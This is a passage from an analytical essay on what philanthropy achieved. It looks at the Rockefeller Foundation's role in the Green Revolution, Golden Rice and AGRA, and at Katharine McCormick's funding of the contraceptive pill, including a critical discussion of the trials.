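Without the foundation, another team might have bred a rice to match IR8, but probably not the stream of varieties that followed it. Breeders in Taiwan had improved their rice in the 1930s, and the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) ran a rice-crossing programme in the 1950s. Breeders at the University of the Philippines crossed an important variety of their own at about the same time as the rice institute crossed IR8. But the institute worked on a much larger scale, averaging over 2,500 rice crosses a year in its early years, while India's whole national programme made no more than a few dozen a year around 1960.

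For wheat, the evidence is stronger that nobody else was close to supplying poor countries with suitable varieties. An American breeder had short wheat by 1949, but research stations in the United States bred almost nothing that farmers in those countries could use directly. Wheat yields began to climb in the 1950s in Mexico, where the foundation was working, but only in the late 1960s in India and most other developing countries, when Mexican seed arrived. If another breeder had been about to supply those countries, the gap would presumably have been shorter. Mexico's government was also building irrigation works and subsidising wheat, so the foundation doesn't deserve credit for the whole gap.

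A reasonable guess is that the foundation brought better wheat forward by several years and, together with the Ford Foundation, better rice by somewhat fewer. Even a much smaller effect would justify the spending. The $83 trillion for ten years is about $690 billion a month if divided evenly. If the foundation hastened the Green Revolution by only a month, and the estimate is ten times too high, the benefit would still be over 100 times the $600 million that the Philanthropy Roundtable says the foundation spent. This is not the return on the foundation's money alone, because governments and farmers paid for much of what produced the benefit. But it suggests that the gift was extremely good under most plausible assumptions about what would have happened without it.

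### A billion lives

Popular writers credit Norman Borlaug with saving a billion lives. The usual source is a 1997 profile in *The Atlantic*, in which the journalist Gregg Easterbrook wrote that Borlaug's kind of farming "may have prevented a billion deaths", but later writers tended to drop the "may".

The claim that a billion lives were saved fails a rough check. A billion deaths over the three decades before the article would have been about 33 million a year, at a time when around 50 million people died each year from all causes. The world's death toll would have had to be two-thirds higher every year for thirty years. No result in the models is close to that. In Evenson and Gollin's worst case, 42 million more children would have been malnourished, and most of them would have survived.

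No one knows how many lives the Green Revolution saved. Gollin and colleagues find that the new varieties lowered the death rates of both infants and adults. But von der Goltz and colleagues, who studied 600,000 births for *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution* (2020), note that there was remarkably little direct evidence of how the varieties affected health. It seems very likely that the varieties saved millions of lives, and plausible that they saved tens of millions. The claim that they saved a billion probably persists because people confuse the number of people the crops saved with the number who eat them.

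### The historians' case

Many historians think the whole story flatters the donors. One of their arguments concerns motive. John Perkins, in *Geopolitics and the Green Revolution* (1997), writes that American officials and foundation staff commonly reasoned after the war that population growth led to hunger, hunger to unrest, and unrest to communism. Nick Cullather's *The Hungry World* (2010) also treats the new crops as part of American Cold War strategy. The foundation's own papers support them. In 1951 its farm advisers wrote that communists made attractive promises to underfed people and that democracy had to deliver more. Nally and Taylor, in *The politics of self-help*, go further and argue that the foundation's charitable aims often became hard to separate from American strategy. They think it also wanted to turn peasants into people who took risks and thought like businessmen.

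Wheat feeds people whatever the motives for breeding it, but those motives matter when judging what would have happened without the foundation. If hunger in Asia alarmed the American government as much as Perkins believes, the government had its own reasons to pay for rice research and might have done so within a few years. This argument applies less well to the foundation's early work in Mexico, which began before the Cold War.

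A second argument, made by the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone, is that India did not need rescuing. He argues that India imported so much wheat in the 1960s partly because American food aid made it cheap, and that Indian harvests had been growing about as fast before the new seed as after it. National totals support his claim about harvests. India's grain harvest grew by about 4% a year from 1950 to 1964 and by about 3.5% a year from 1964 to 1971, though the choice of years affects the comparison, since severe droughts followed the good harvest of 1964. But Indian wheat yields had hardly risen before the Mexican seed arrived, and much of the earlier growth in harvests came from farming more land, which could not continue indefinitely. Stone's evidence weakens the claim that the seed saved India from starvation more than it weakens the claim that the seed was valuable.

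IATP, an American advocacy group on farming and trade, raises similar doubts about the whole world. It argues that the Green Revolution was not a primary cause of falling hunger, and that its admirers mistake correlation for causation. Comparing crops with different release dates answers this objection fairly well for yields and less directly for incomes, but doesn't settle it for hunger. FAO figures show that food production per person in developing countries rose by only 15 to 20% over about fifty years, so other causes, such as better wages and public health, could have contributed substantially to the fall in hunger. But the population of those countries grew enormously over the same period, so even holding food per person steady would have been an achievement.

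The hardest criticism to answer is that the Mexican programme failed the people it set out to help. *Peasant Friendly Plant Breeding and the Early Years of the Green Revolution* (Harwood, 2019) shows from the foundation's archives that the programme did not neglect poor farmers in its early years. The foundation's advisers made corn the priority because most small farmers grew it, and they thought worn-out soil was a more urgent problem than poor seed. The programme's early synthetic corn, which farmers could resow, yielded about 30% more than the standard variety.

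Getting any of this to the farms was difficult. By 1946 all three of the foundation's scientific advisers wanted Mexico to build a proper extension service, with agents who would visit farmers and teach them new methods. The existing agents had no transport, so they mailed leaflets to people who often could not read. The foundation hired a specialist to help the ministry plan a new service, but he got little cooperation and resigned. The ministry set one up in 1953. Meanwhile, a government commission controlled the distribution of corn seed, and the foundation's advisers feared that large landowners would get most of it.

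Harwood suggests several reasons why the programme drifted away from small farmers, but doesn't claim to know which mattered most. The Mexican governments of the 1940s relied on the support of businessmen and large landowners, and saw big commercial farms as the way to pay for industry. The foundation had no control over the extension service and found it hard to work with Mexican scientists. Its own staff also seem to have taken the easier path. J. George Harrar, the programme's director, called the idea of hiring an agricultural economist "dangerous", and the foundation didn't hire one until 1956. Edwin Wellhausen, who ran the corn breeding, later said that his team had not been much concerned with dry areas. When the advisers returned in 1962, they were disturbed to find most peasants' lives largely unchanged.

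Evenson and Gollin reply to this kind of criticism that it's unreasonable to blame plant breeders for failing to spread income more fairly. Harwood acknowledges that a programme with half a dozen scientists could not have advised every farmer in Mexico, but he points out that German states had set up breeding stations for peasant farmers around 1900, with good results. So breeding for small farms was possible if a government wanted to reach them. The foundation might at least have run a trial in one region to show the ministry how to do it.

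Elsewhere, too, the gains depended on where a farmer lived. The new varieties lowered food prices, which helped everyone who bought food. But as Evenson and Gollin note, farmers gained only if their costs fell by more than their prices did. A farmer on dry land whose yield stayed the same earned less from the same harvest. Richard Bradfield, one of the three scientists who had designed the Mexican programme, worked at the rice institute in the 1960s and objected that its varieties ignored the two-thirds of Asian rice farmers who had no irrigation. Later breeding partly met this criticism. By one estimate, the first short rice varieties would have suited only about 35% of India's irrigated and rain-fed rice land, and resistance to pests and diseases raised the figure above 80%.

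### What the harvests cost

The new farming used a lot of water and chemicals. In the Indian Punjab, where farmers adopted it most fully, irrigation wells have steadily lowered the water table. Farmers also replaced many traditional varieties with a few modern ones, and planted cereals where they had once grown beans and lentils. According to *Hidden Hunger in the Age of Abundance*, a review of nutrition research, high-yielding wheat and rice contain lower concentrations of essential vitamins and minerals than traditional types, so people can get enough calories and still be malnourished.

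Defenders of the Green Revolution answer that lower yields would have meant ploughing more land. Gollin and his co-authors find that farmers used less land for food crops than they would have without the new varieties. Evenson and Gollin write in the *Science* article, quoted in Mantell (2003), that it is "unclear what alternative scenario" would have fed the growing population with less environmental harm. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the world should have done without the new varieties, but a weaker one to Bradfield, who wanted the same institutes to breed for other conditions. IAASTD, an international assessment of farm science, rates the effects of crop breeding on development from −2 to +5, which seems a fair summary of a large benefit with real costs.

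### Golden Rice

Rockefeller itself paid for an attempt to address one of the nutritional problems. White rice contains no vitamin A, and many children in poor rice-eating families get too little of it, which can blind or kill them. From the mid-1980s the foundation spent more than $100 million over about 17 years on a rice biotechnology programme, which trained scientists in Asia and paid for laboratory work that companies had largely ignored. It helped fund Ingo Potrykus in Zurich and Peter Beyer in Freiburg, who were trying to make rice grains produce beta-carotene, the yellow pigment that the body turns into vitamin A.

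In January 2000 they and their colleagues reported in *Science* that they had done it, using genes from a daffodil and a bacterium. The scientific bet was a clear success, since many experts had doubted it could be done. But the rice was far from ready as a food, because even the best grains contained 1.6 micrograms of carotenoids per gram, too little to do much good. In 2005, scientists at the seed company Syngenta replaced the daffodil gene with one from corn and raised the level to as much as 37 micrograms.

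Breeders then had to move the trait into rice that farmers wanted to grow. This took longer than expected, partly because one promising version yielded less than ordinary rice in field trials. Opponents of genetically modified crops campaigned against Golden Rice throughout. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial planting. Farmers and activists, including Greenpeace, went to court, and in April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits because it was not satisfied that the rice had been shown to be safe. By then, 24 years after the Zurich result, no country was growing Golden Rice on more than a small scale.

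Supporters of Golden Rice blame the campaigners and the courts for the delay, and some children have probably gone blind or died because of it. The foundation had faced few such obstacles with ordinary breeding, since farmers could plant Borlaug's wheat as soon as a government let it in. But Golden Rice also gave farmers less reason to plant it. IR8 had spread quickly because farmers could see the larger harvest and sell it. Golden Rice yields at best the same harvest as before, and the benefit goes to the children who eat it, so somebody else has to persuade farmers to grow it and families to buy it. Governments can also give children vitamin A capsules, so they were never as desperate for the new rice as India had been for wheat in 1966.

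### A green revolution for Africa

Sub-Saharan Africa gained little from the original Green Revolution. Evenson and Gollin estimate that in the 1970s and 1980s crop breeding added about 1% a year to farm growth in Asia, but only a quarter as much in Africa. African countries spent at least as much on farm research and advice, relative to the value of their crops, as Asian countries did, so lack of money was not the main reason.

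Africa lacked suitable crop varieties. Breeders of wheat and rice could start from decades of work in rich countries, but nobody had done the same for cassava, millet and many of Africa's other crops. As a short cut, breeders first brought in varieties from Asia and Latin America, but most did badly. Evenson and Gollin compare this with hybrid corn in the United States, which reached Alabama about 20 years after Iowa because breeders had to start again with plants suited to the South. African farmers began to get varieties bred for local conditions in the 1980s, and more of them were adopting modern varieties by the 2000s.

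The timing therefore looked promising when the Rockefeller and Gates foundations launched the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa (AGRA) in 2006, with $50 million from Rockefeller and $100 million from Gates. AGRA applied a lesson from earlier failures by paying for African scientists to breed crops for African fields. It also trained African plant breeders, supported small seed companies and village shops, and encouraged governments to subsidise seed and fertiliser. It aimed to double the yields and incomes of 30 million small farming households and halve food insecurity in 20 countries by 2020.

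Timothy Wise, a researcher at Tufts University, examined AGRA's results in *Failing Africa's Farmers* (2020). AGRA would not give him its monitoring data, so he used national statistics for the 13 countries where it mainly worked. Staple crop yields rose by 18% over 12 years, which was far short of doubling and not much faster than before. The number of undernourished people rose by about 30%. Corn yields rose by 29%, more than those of most crops, but millet yields fell by around a fifth as farmers and subsidies moved towards corn. By then AGRA had raised almost $1 billion, and African governments were spending up to $1 billion a year on subsidies.

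AGRA objected that Wise had published without peer review and without asking for its comments. A more serious weakness is that national totals can't isolate AGRA's effect. Wars, droughts and population growth also affect the number of hungry people, and harvests might have been worse without the programme. But AGRA's targets were so large that meeting them would have been visible in national statistics. Wise's figures are therefore good evidence that AGRA missed its targets, but much weaker evidence that it had no effect.

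The consultancy Mathematica, with access to much better data, evaluated AGRA's work from 2017 to 2021 for the Gates Foundation. It reported that AGRA had not met its main goal for that period of raising the incomes and food security of 9 million small farmers. Yield results were mixed, and the farmers who gained tended to be younger, male and better off. Mathematica assessed AGRA's work with seed companies and government policy more favorably. In 2022 AGRA announced a new strategy and dropped the words "green revolution" from its name, keeping only the initials.

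AGRA had more money and more experienced advisers than the Mexican programme had in its early years. But it had no single variety that could do for Africa what IR8 did for Asia, and perhaps nobody could have bred one, because African farmers grow many different crops in very different conditions. Only about 5% of the region's cropland is irrigated, so a farmer who buys fertiliser may lose the money if the rains fail. The Indian government had spent years building canals and expanding fertiliser supplies before the new wheat arrived. Most governments in the countries where AGRA worked had not done the equivalent, and donors could not afford to do it for them.

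## How did one private donor bring about the contraceptive pill?

One donor's contribution looks easier to isolate for the contraceptive pill than for the Green Revolution, which had so many funders that nobody can say exactly what the Rockefeller Foundation added. Katharine McCormick gave most of the early money herself, to one small laboratory, and a drug was on sale as a contraceptive seven years later. Her gifts came to about $2 million. She paid to turn existing hormones into a contraceptive, which hardly anybody else was willing to do. Two companies had already made the hormones, and the discovery behind the pill was 16 years old when she wrote her first cheque.

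### What scientists already knew

A woman's ovaries normally release an egg about once a month, which is called *ovulation*. The spot the egg came from then becomes a small gland that makes progesterone, a hormone that prepares the womb for pregnancy. If the woman conceives, her body keeps making progesterone, which stops her from ovulating while she is pregnant. A woman who takes enough progesterone can therefore stop ovulating without being pregnant.

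Scientists had suspected this for decades. The Austrian physiologist Ludwig Haberlandt transplanted ovaries from pregnant rabbits and guinea pigs into other females, which became temporarily sterile, and in 1921 he suggested using the effect for contraception. In 1937 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania found that rabbits given progesterone just after mating did not ovulate. In 1945 Fuller Albright, a professor at Harvard, proposed a daily contraceptive pill made from synthetic oestrogen, the other main female hormone.

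Progesterone was too expensive for this at first, because companies extracted it in tiny amounts from sources such as pigs' ovaries. Then the chemist Russell Marker worked out how to make it from a wild Mexican yam, and in 1944 he helped found Syntex, a company in Mexico City, to sell the hormone. According to American Heritage's *The Story Of The Pill* (2024), which draws on interviews with some of the pill's developers, the price fell from $18 a gram in 1945 to 48 cents in 1952.

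Cheap progesterone still worked poorly when swallowed, because the body breaks most of it down before it can act. Syntex's Carl Djerassi solved this in 1951 with norethindrone, a synthetic hormone that acts like progesterone and works by mouth. *A detailed review of pharmacokinetics/pharmacodynamics of progestogens in oral contraception* (Gaspard, Chatel and colleagues, 2026) dates a very similar compound, norethynodrel, to the same year. Frank Colton made it at G. D. Searle, a drug company in Chicago, and the body quickly converts it into norethindrone. Neither company was looking for a contraceptive; doctors wanted such hormones to treat menstrual disorders and prevent miscarriages.

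### Why nobody would test them

The law was one obstacle. The Comstock Act of 1873 banned the distribution of information about contraception, and many states passed similar laws. In the 1950s thirty states still restricted the sale or use of contraceptives, according to PBS's *Katharine Dexter McCormick (1875-1967)*. Massachusetts, where the pill's developers worked, had one of the strictest laws. It was a felony there to sell or prescribe a contraceptive, or even to give out information about one, according to *15.10 The Pill* (2025), an episode of the women's history podcast Her Half of History. Scientists could study rabbits without much risk, but a trial required giving contraceptives to women. Jonathan Eig, who wrote a history of the pill, said in an interview published by WFDD that the researchers could have gone to prison for some of their work.

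Companies also worried about their reputations, because the contraceptive business had a sleazy image. Searle's public relations staff warned that contraceptives could ruin the company's reputation. Companies that sold other drugs to Catholic doctors and hospitals had to consider that they might lose those customers.

The US government funded medical research but spent little on birth control. Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who lobbied Congress for medical research, said in an interview (Columbia University Libraries, *Mary Lasker*, 2006) that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, spent about $6 million a year on fertility control out of $880 million, or less than 1%. She said this was largely because NIH officials feared that Catholic congressmen would retaliate by cutting the agency's budget. The $880 million total dates her figures to the 1960s,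 when the pill was already on sale. A decade earlier there had been even less money. Ingle (1971), in *Gregory Goodwin Pincus*, a memoir of the biologist who led the work on the pill, recalls that neither the government nor the large foundations would pay for research on controlling fertility.

Scientists had little reason to push for a contraceptive pill. In April 1953 a panel of a dozen doctors and academics reported on the state of research on fertility control for the Conservation Foundation, an American environmental group. *The Physiological Approach to Fertility Control* found great "social barriers" to the research and predicted that reputable scientists would go on avoiding it unless somebody organised a programme.

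Gregory Pincus had less of a reputation to protect. In the 1930s he had become famous for producing fatherless rabbits from unfertilised eggs, and newspapers speculated about doing the same with people. Harvard then declined to promote him, which ended his job there. His friend Hudson Hoagland blamed jealousy and antisemitism. In 1944 the two men set up their own laboratory, the Worcester Foundation for Experimental Biology, where no university could object to their research.

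### One cheque and then many

Margaret Sanger brought Pincus into the project. She had opened the first American birth control clinic in 1916, gone to jail several times for her campaign, and founded what became the Planned Parenthood Federation of America. In about 1950 she asked Pincus whether he could develop a better contraceptive. He applied to Planned Parenthood for $3,100, made up of a $1,000 stipend for his colleague Min Chueh Chang, $1,200 for rabbits, $600 to feed them and $300 for supplies. Sanger replied that the organization had $2,000.

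Chang went ahead anyway and began repeating the Pennsylvania experiment on 21 April 1951. He got the same result. He then found that progesterone also worked in rats, which are a better guide to women because they ovulate whether or not they mate. The next stage was to test it on people, and $2,000 would cover little of the cost.

McCormick had the money and a long-standing interest in contraception. She had a biology degree from MIT, had been a leader of the campaign for women's votes, and in the 1920s had smuggled diaphragms into the country for Sanger's clinics. Her husband Stanley, an heir to the International Harvester fortune, developed schizophrenia soon after their wedding, and for decades his family had a say in how she spent the money. He died in 1947. Accounts of her inheritance range from $15 million to $40 million, and the estate took about five years to settle. While she waited,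 she wrote to Sanger to ask about the prospects for contraceptive research.

According to PBS, Sanger took McCormick to Worcester to meet Pincus on 8 June 1953, and McCormick wrote him a cheque for $40,000, twenty times what Planned Parenthood had found for him. American Heritage dates the meeting and cheque to early 1951, but notes that none of the three people present wrote anything down about it. The later date makes more sense, because Pincus would hardly have needed to haggle over rabbit food if he already had $40,000, and McCormick did not yet control her husband's estate in 1951. American Heritage also reports Pincus's widow's account that McCormick kept asking him how much he needed until he offhandedly named $125,000. McCormick promised him the rest once she had made arrangements with her financial adviser.

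After that, McCormick gave $150,000 to $180,000 a year, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable. A lawyer who had worked for her bank recalled in a letter to American Heritage (1993) that part of his job was to make sure her money reached Worcester every month. Sanger suggested that she also support scientists at several universities. McCormick, who was in her late seventies, refused because she wanted a product soon, not general knowledge. She moved from California to the east coast to follow the work and constantly urged the researchers to speed up the drug trials.

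McCormick's strategy was riskier than Sanger's. The Conservation Foundation's panel had described 25 possible approaches, and some members thought that others were as promising as progesterone. The panel was especially keen to test a compound from lemon and orange peel that a Boston doctor claimed had prevented conception in couples who took it. The compound never became a contraceptive. Spreading $150,000 a year evenly over all 25 approaches would have given each $6,000, enough for animal experiments but not for a large trial. McCormick's choice succeeded partly because Pincus already had good results from animals when she met him. It also depended on luck, since she could not have known how well the new synthetic hormones would work.

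### From fertility treatment to contraceptive

Pincus was not a physician and could not give drugs to women himself, so he recruited John Rock, a Catholic gynaecologist at Harvard who was already using the same hormones to treat infertility. Rock believed that some women could not conceive because their wombs and Fallopian tubes were underdeveloped, and that a course of hormones would help these organs mature. He had given oestrogen and progesterone to 80 infertile women, and 13 became pregnant soon after the treatment ended.

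Pincus suggested leaving out the oestrogen, because large doses caused cancer in animals. He also suggested giving progesterone for 20 days of each cycle, starting on the fifth day, so that the women would still have a monthly bleed during the break. Rock tried this as a fertility treatment on 30 volunteers, four of whom became pregnant afterwards. But Pincus wanted to know whether the women had stopped ovulating while they were taking progesterone.

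Progesterone appeared to prevent ovulation in most cycles, but the tests disagreed on how often. Pincus's paper *The hormonal control of ovulation and early development* reports on 69 cycles in which women took the hormone by mouth. Body temperature indicated ovulation in 27% of them, samples of the womb lining in 18%, and vaginal smears in 6%. In untreated cycles, all three tests indicated ovulation every time. A method that might fail in a quarter of cycles was no use as a contraceptive, and the women had to swallow 300 to 400 milligrams a day.

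Pincus then asked roughly a dozen drug companies for synthetic versions and received 15 compounds. Chang tested them on animals and found that Syntex's norethindrone and Searle's norethynodrel were the most effective. Rock gave these two to women on the same 20-day schedule. A daily dose of 40 milligrams of norethindrone, or 20 of norethynodrel, was enough to stop ovulation.

Pincus announced the results in October 1955 at a Planned Parenthood conference in Tokyo. Rock thought it was much too early, refused to go, and urged Pincus to stay home too. McCormick paid for Pincus and Chang to travel. Chang told the conference that scientists knew so little about reproduction that they had to work by trial and error. Pincus said that the laboratory would "undoubtedly" achieve its aim of preventing conception without physical harm. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, about 60 women had taken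 the drugs by the time he went public, none for longer than a year.

Pincus chose Searle's norethynodrel for the large trials, partly because Syntex's norethindrone had shown slight masculinising effects in animals. He also had commercial reasons. He had been a consultant for Searle for years, and Searle could sell a finished drug to doctors, while Syntex sold its hormones in bulk to other companies. At about this time, the researchers noticed that some women bled in the middle of their cycles and others did not. Women who took a pure batch of norethynodrel tended to bleed, while those who took a batch containing traces of mestranol, an oestrogen left over from manufacture, did not. Pincus's team therefore asked Searle to add a small, fixed amount of mestranol to every tablet. Most contraceptive pills still combine two hormones.

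The first large trial started in April 1956 on a new housing estate near San Juan, Puerto Rico, and a second began in Haiti a year later. The Philanthropy Roundtable says that Pincus went public early to press the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval. In 1957 the FDA approved the tablet, under the name Enovid, for menstrual disorders but not for contraception, which it approved in 1960. ABA Journal's *May 9, 1960* dates that approval to 9 May, while *Turning scientific serendipity into discoveries in breast cancer research and treatment* dates it to 23 June, probably because the FDA announced its decision in May and completed the formalities in June. Some state bans on contraception lasted until the Supreme Court's Griswold ruling of 1965.

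### Was she the only funder?

The Philanthropy Roundtable calls McCormick "the sole and entire funder" of the work, while PBS credits her with "almost every single dollar". Ms. Magazine's *The Forgotten Mother of the Contraceptive Pill* says she provided almost all of the funding and, like the Philanthropy Roundtable, puts her total at about $2 million. People closer to the research were less emphatic. Ingle, who knew Pincus well, writes that the programme would have been "greatly handicapped" without her, and that the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation and Searle contributed later, followed by the Ford Foundation and the NIH. *In memoriam* (Strauss and Mastroianni, 2005), an obituary of one of the trial doctors, credits her with "initial funds". Lasker remembered only "some few hundred thousand dollars".

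Much of the disagreement may be about which years to count. At $150,000 to $180,000 a year, McCormick would have given between $1.05 million and $1.26 million by the middle of 1960. She would have needed another four to six years to reach the usual total of $2 million, and Ingle says she went on giving until she died in 1967. So that total probably includes much research done after the pill was on sale. Lasker's figure looks too low whichever years are counted, but it was a passing remark by someone who had no part in the gifts.

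Searle's contribution is harder to value, because much of it was not in cash. The company had financed Pincus's first research after Harvard and employed him as a consultant. It invented the hormone, supplied it for the trials, made the tablets and paid to market them once the FDA had approved them. Searle also owned the patent. Chang later regretted that Pincus had not asked for a share, which could have paid for research in Worcester for many years.

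Sanger found the scientist and the donor and introduced them, which cost almost nothing. In a tribute written in the late 1950s and reprinted in a newsletter as *Our Margaret Sanger* (McCormick, 1999), McCormick gives Sanger the credit for the whole cause and does not mention her own money. Calling McCormick the sole funder is wrong, but it is close to the truth for 1953 to 1956, when the researchers moved from animals to women and no company would admit to wanting a contraceptive.

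### The women who took it first

The researchers chose Puerto Rico because it had birth control clinics, a government worried about population growth, and residents who were unlikely to move away during the study. They could also work openly there, unlike in Massachusetts. The women were mostly poor and had few good alternatives. The Conservation Foundation's report quotes a survey which found that sterilisation followed 19.3% of all hospital births on the island in 1949, and as many as 70% in some hospitals. In Haiti the invitation came from the dictator François Duvalier, so women there had even less protection if something went wrong.

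Accounts differ on whether the women in the trials gave informed consent. Anne Merrill and Mary Ellen Johnson, who had worked on the trials, told American Heritage that each volunteer heard about the likely side effects and a remote chance of permanent injury or death, and that hardly any changed their minds. The women's greatest fear was that the doctors would turn them down. The Philanthropy Roundtable says researchers tested the drugs on women "without their consent or even knowledge". *A review of recommendations, efficacy, and patient safety for over-the-counter norgestrel*, a medical article, says the studies relied on a lack of informed consent among Puerto Rican women.

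Merrill and Johnson had an obvious interest in remembering the trials kindly. But women who went to a birth control clinic and asked for the pill must have known it was a contraceptive, so the charge that they knew nothing does not fit them. It may fit some of the earlier tests better. Rock's patients had agreed to a fertility treatment, and it isn't clear how much they knew about what Pincus hoped to learn from it. In Puerto Rico the more serious problem was that nobody could have told the women the risks. Merrill admitted that the team wasn't even sure that women who stopped taking the pill would go on to have both boys and girls.

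Enovid contained very high doses of two hormones: 9.85 milligrams of norethynodrel, which is progesterone-like, and 150 micrograms of mestranol, an oestrogen. Modern pills contain 0.1 to 3 milligrams of a progesterone-like hormone and 20 to 50 micrograms of oestrogen, according to *Combined Oral Contraceptives and the Risk of Thrombosis*. Women in the trials suffered nausea, dizziness, headaches, swelling, tender breasts and irregular bleeding. American Heritage notes that these symptoms suggested to the researchers that a lower dose might be enough, but the FDA approved Enovid as a contraceptive at the original strength.

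The most dangerous side effect, blood clots, became known later. In 1966 Britain's Medical Research Council reported that women on the pill were about nine times as likely as others to go to hospital with a clot, and about seven times as likely to die of one. The risk of death was still small, at 1.3 a year for every 100,000 users in their twenties and 3.4 for those aged 35 to 44. At these rates, the roughly 15,000 women who took Enovid in Puerto Rico and Haiti would have less than one such death a year between them, so the trials were too small to measure the risk. The trial plans could still have included careful follow-up, but they did not. One of the doctors, Celso-Ramón García, kept going back to Puerto Rico to examine the women, which Strauss and Mastroianni describe as a personal mission that the study protocol did not require. His examinations helped to reveal rare side effects and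 persuade companies to lower the dose.

Defenders of the trials point out that pregnancy was more dangerous than the pill. The Medical Research Council put deaths from blood clots in pregnancy at 30 per 100,000 a year, many times the figure for the pill. This is a strong argument in the case of a woman in Haiti in 1957 who would otherwise have had another child, but a weaker one for an American who would otherwise have used a diaphragm, which doesn't cause clots. Cancer tests also reassured the team, because they found suspicious cells in 1.6% of 6,000 users, compared with 3.6% of 3,000 other women. But doctors had examined the volunteers and rejected those they considered unfit, so the users were probably already healthier.

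McCormick's impatience probably made some of this worse. She paid for the trip to Tokyo, where Pincus promised more than Rock thought the evidence could support, and she pressed for faster trials. Because most of the money came from her, Pincus could spend it without a committee of outside scientists approving his plans. But there is no sign that she chose the dose, picked the women or discouraged anyone from warning them. Pincus was ambitious enough to hurry without her, and doctors then often asked for much less consent than they would now. Ingle thought the testing had been done "in the best possible way". That is too generous, but he was writing a memoir in tribute to a dead friend.

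McCormick could most easily have changed the follow-up on side effects, which would have cost little and delayed nothing. The Harvard Crimson's *Ford Grant Aids Medical School's Birth Pill Probe* (1966) describes what it calls the nation's first large-scale study of the pill's side effects, which began six years after the pill went on sale. The Ford Foundation funded the study with $367,000, about two years of McCormick's usual giving.

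### How long would the world have waited?

There is a good case that McCormick brought the pill forward by only a few years. The hormones already existed, and doctors were testing them on women for other reasons. Djerassi told Web of Stories that Edward Tyler, a medical director of Planned Parenthood, ran the first clinical test of norethindrone. Searle would probably have sold norethynodrel for menstrual disorders anyway, and doctors would have noticed sooner or later that women who took it did not become pregnant. They could then have prescribed it as a contraceptive without saying so.

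Other people also had the idea of a contraceptive pill. Two months before McCormick's first cheque, the Conservation Foundation's panel listed progesterone among its leads and predicted that related compounds might work better. It calculated that a daily dose of 25 milligrams would cost about $5 a year. It also described a box of 30 coloured pills, of which only the six pink ones in the middle contained a drug, so that a woman could take one every day without counting. A researcher had interviewed more than 75 experts to prepare for the panel. John D. Rockefeller III had helped to convene a conference on population the year before, so rich donors were starting to take an interest. If McCormick had spent her money on something else, one of them might have paid for a trial by the late 1950s.

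Other companies followed quickly once the pill was on sale. Ortho-Novum, a rival pill containing norethindrone, reached the American market in 1962. The British chemical company ICI had started earlier. In *Tamoxifen from Failed Contraceptive Pill to Best-Selling Breast Cancer Medicine*, Quirke (2017) uses company records to show that the biologist Arthur Walpole surveyed the prospects for an oral contraceptive in 1956, and that ICI had a project under way before 1960.

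Companies passed up earlier chances to develop a contraceptive, which is evidence for a longer delay. Albright's proposal of 1945 needed only a synthetic oestrogen, and cheap ones were already available, but no company took it up. Syntex and Searle had compounds that worked by mouth from the early 1950s but did not develop them as contraceptives until Pincus got involved. Even in 1956, with a trial under way in Puerto Rico, Searle wasn't sure it wanted to enter the business, and it hesitated for another two or three years. Companies rushed in after 1960, but by then Searle had shown that a contraceptive could make money without ruining its maker, so the rush is little evidence of whether any of them would have gone first.

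ICI's project is weaker evidence of independent progress than it looks, because it began after Pincus had made headlines in Tokyo. It also failed to produce a contraceptive. In 1962 its chemists made a compound that was meant to prevent pregnancy, but it stimulated ovulation in women and eventually became tamoxifen, a leading breast cancer drug. A company that decided to develop a contraceptive in the 1950s could therefore still have lacked one ten years later.

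A late start might also have led to further delay. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of babies, Congress made drug approval much stricter. A contraceptive for healthy young women would have been harder to bring to the FDA in the next few years, at least on evidence like Pincus's.

Without McCormick, doctors would most likely have started prescribing a menstrual drug as a contraceptive in the early 1960s, and a company would probably have won approval for one later in the decade. This suggests that she brought the pill forward by about five years, though anything from two to ten is plausible. If she gained five years, each cost her at most $400,000, counting the whole $2 million. Millions of women were taking the pill within a few years of its approval, so her gift was extraordinarily good value by the simple calculation for a technology that arrives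 sooner.

### A daily pill that women control

McCormick also influenced what kind of contraceptive came first. Eig (2014) writes in *The Birth of the Pill* that Sanger asked Pincus for something cheap and biological that a woman could swallow each morning "with or without the consent of the man" in her bed. McCormick wanted the same thing. Condoms depended on the man, and a diaphragm was hard to hide from him. A woman could take a pill hours before sex and tell no one, and she could stop whenever she wanted a child.

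Others in the field had different priorities. The Conservation Foundation's panel was mainly concerned with population growth in poor countries. It wanted a method that people could use without education or privacy, ideally one that would last for months or years after a single treatment. Governments might pay for it. The panel was therefore interested in injections that would make women immune to sperm, and in better operations to sterilise men. It also considered testosterone, which appeared to stop men from producing sperm and might cost about $5 a year. But it saw a drawback in any method for men, because treating only some of them would hardly reduce births if couples were not faithful. Walpole at ICI wanted a drug that people would need to take only occasionally.

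If the population planners had funded the first hormonal contraceptive, it might well have been a long-lasting one. That would have been more reliable for women who forget pills and more convenient for many others. But a woman can't undo an injection the next day, and a government that wants fewer births may not take much care to get her consent. The daily pill left the decision with the woman, if she could get a prescription.

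The pill, the design she chose, remains one of the most widely used contraceptives in the United States, although women can now also use hormonal implants, injections and devices placed in the womb. Its best-documented social effects come from letting women control when they have children. In the early 1970s some states let unmarried women obtain it at 18 instead of 21. The norgestrel review reports that women in states with earlier access were 10 to 20% more likely to be in college at 21, and that their earnings grew faster into their forties. It is less clear how much of this depended on the pill's form, since a long-lasting contraceptive that women could choose freely might have helped them just as much.

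The same design limited who benefited at first. Women needed a steady supply of a daily pill, and in the United States they also needed a doctor's prescription. These requirements suited American women with money better than the villagers the Conservation Foundation had in mind.

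## Can donors create the research field a technology grows from?

Katharine McCormick wanted a product soon, so she refused to fund research for general knowledge. By contrast, Warren Weaver, who later helped start the Mexican crop programme, ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division from 1932 and for nearly twenty years spent most of its budget on bringing the instruments of physics and chemistry to biology. In 1938 he named the resulting field *molecular biology*, and genetic engineering grew out of it in the early 1970s. Admirers treat Weaver as the best example of *field-building*, funding the people, training, posts, meetings and journals that a new area of research needs.

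### How Weaver spent the money

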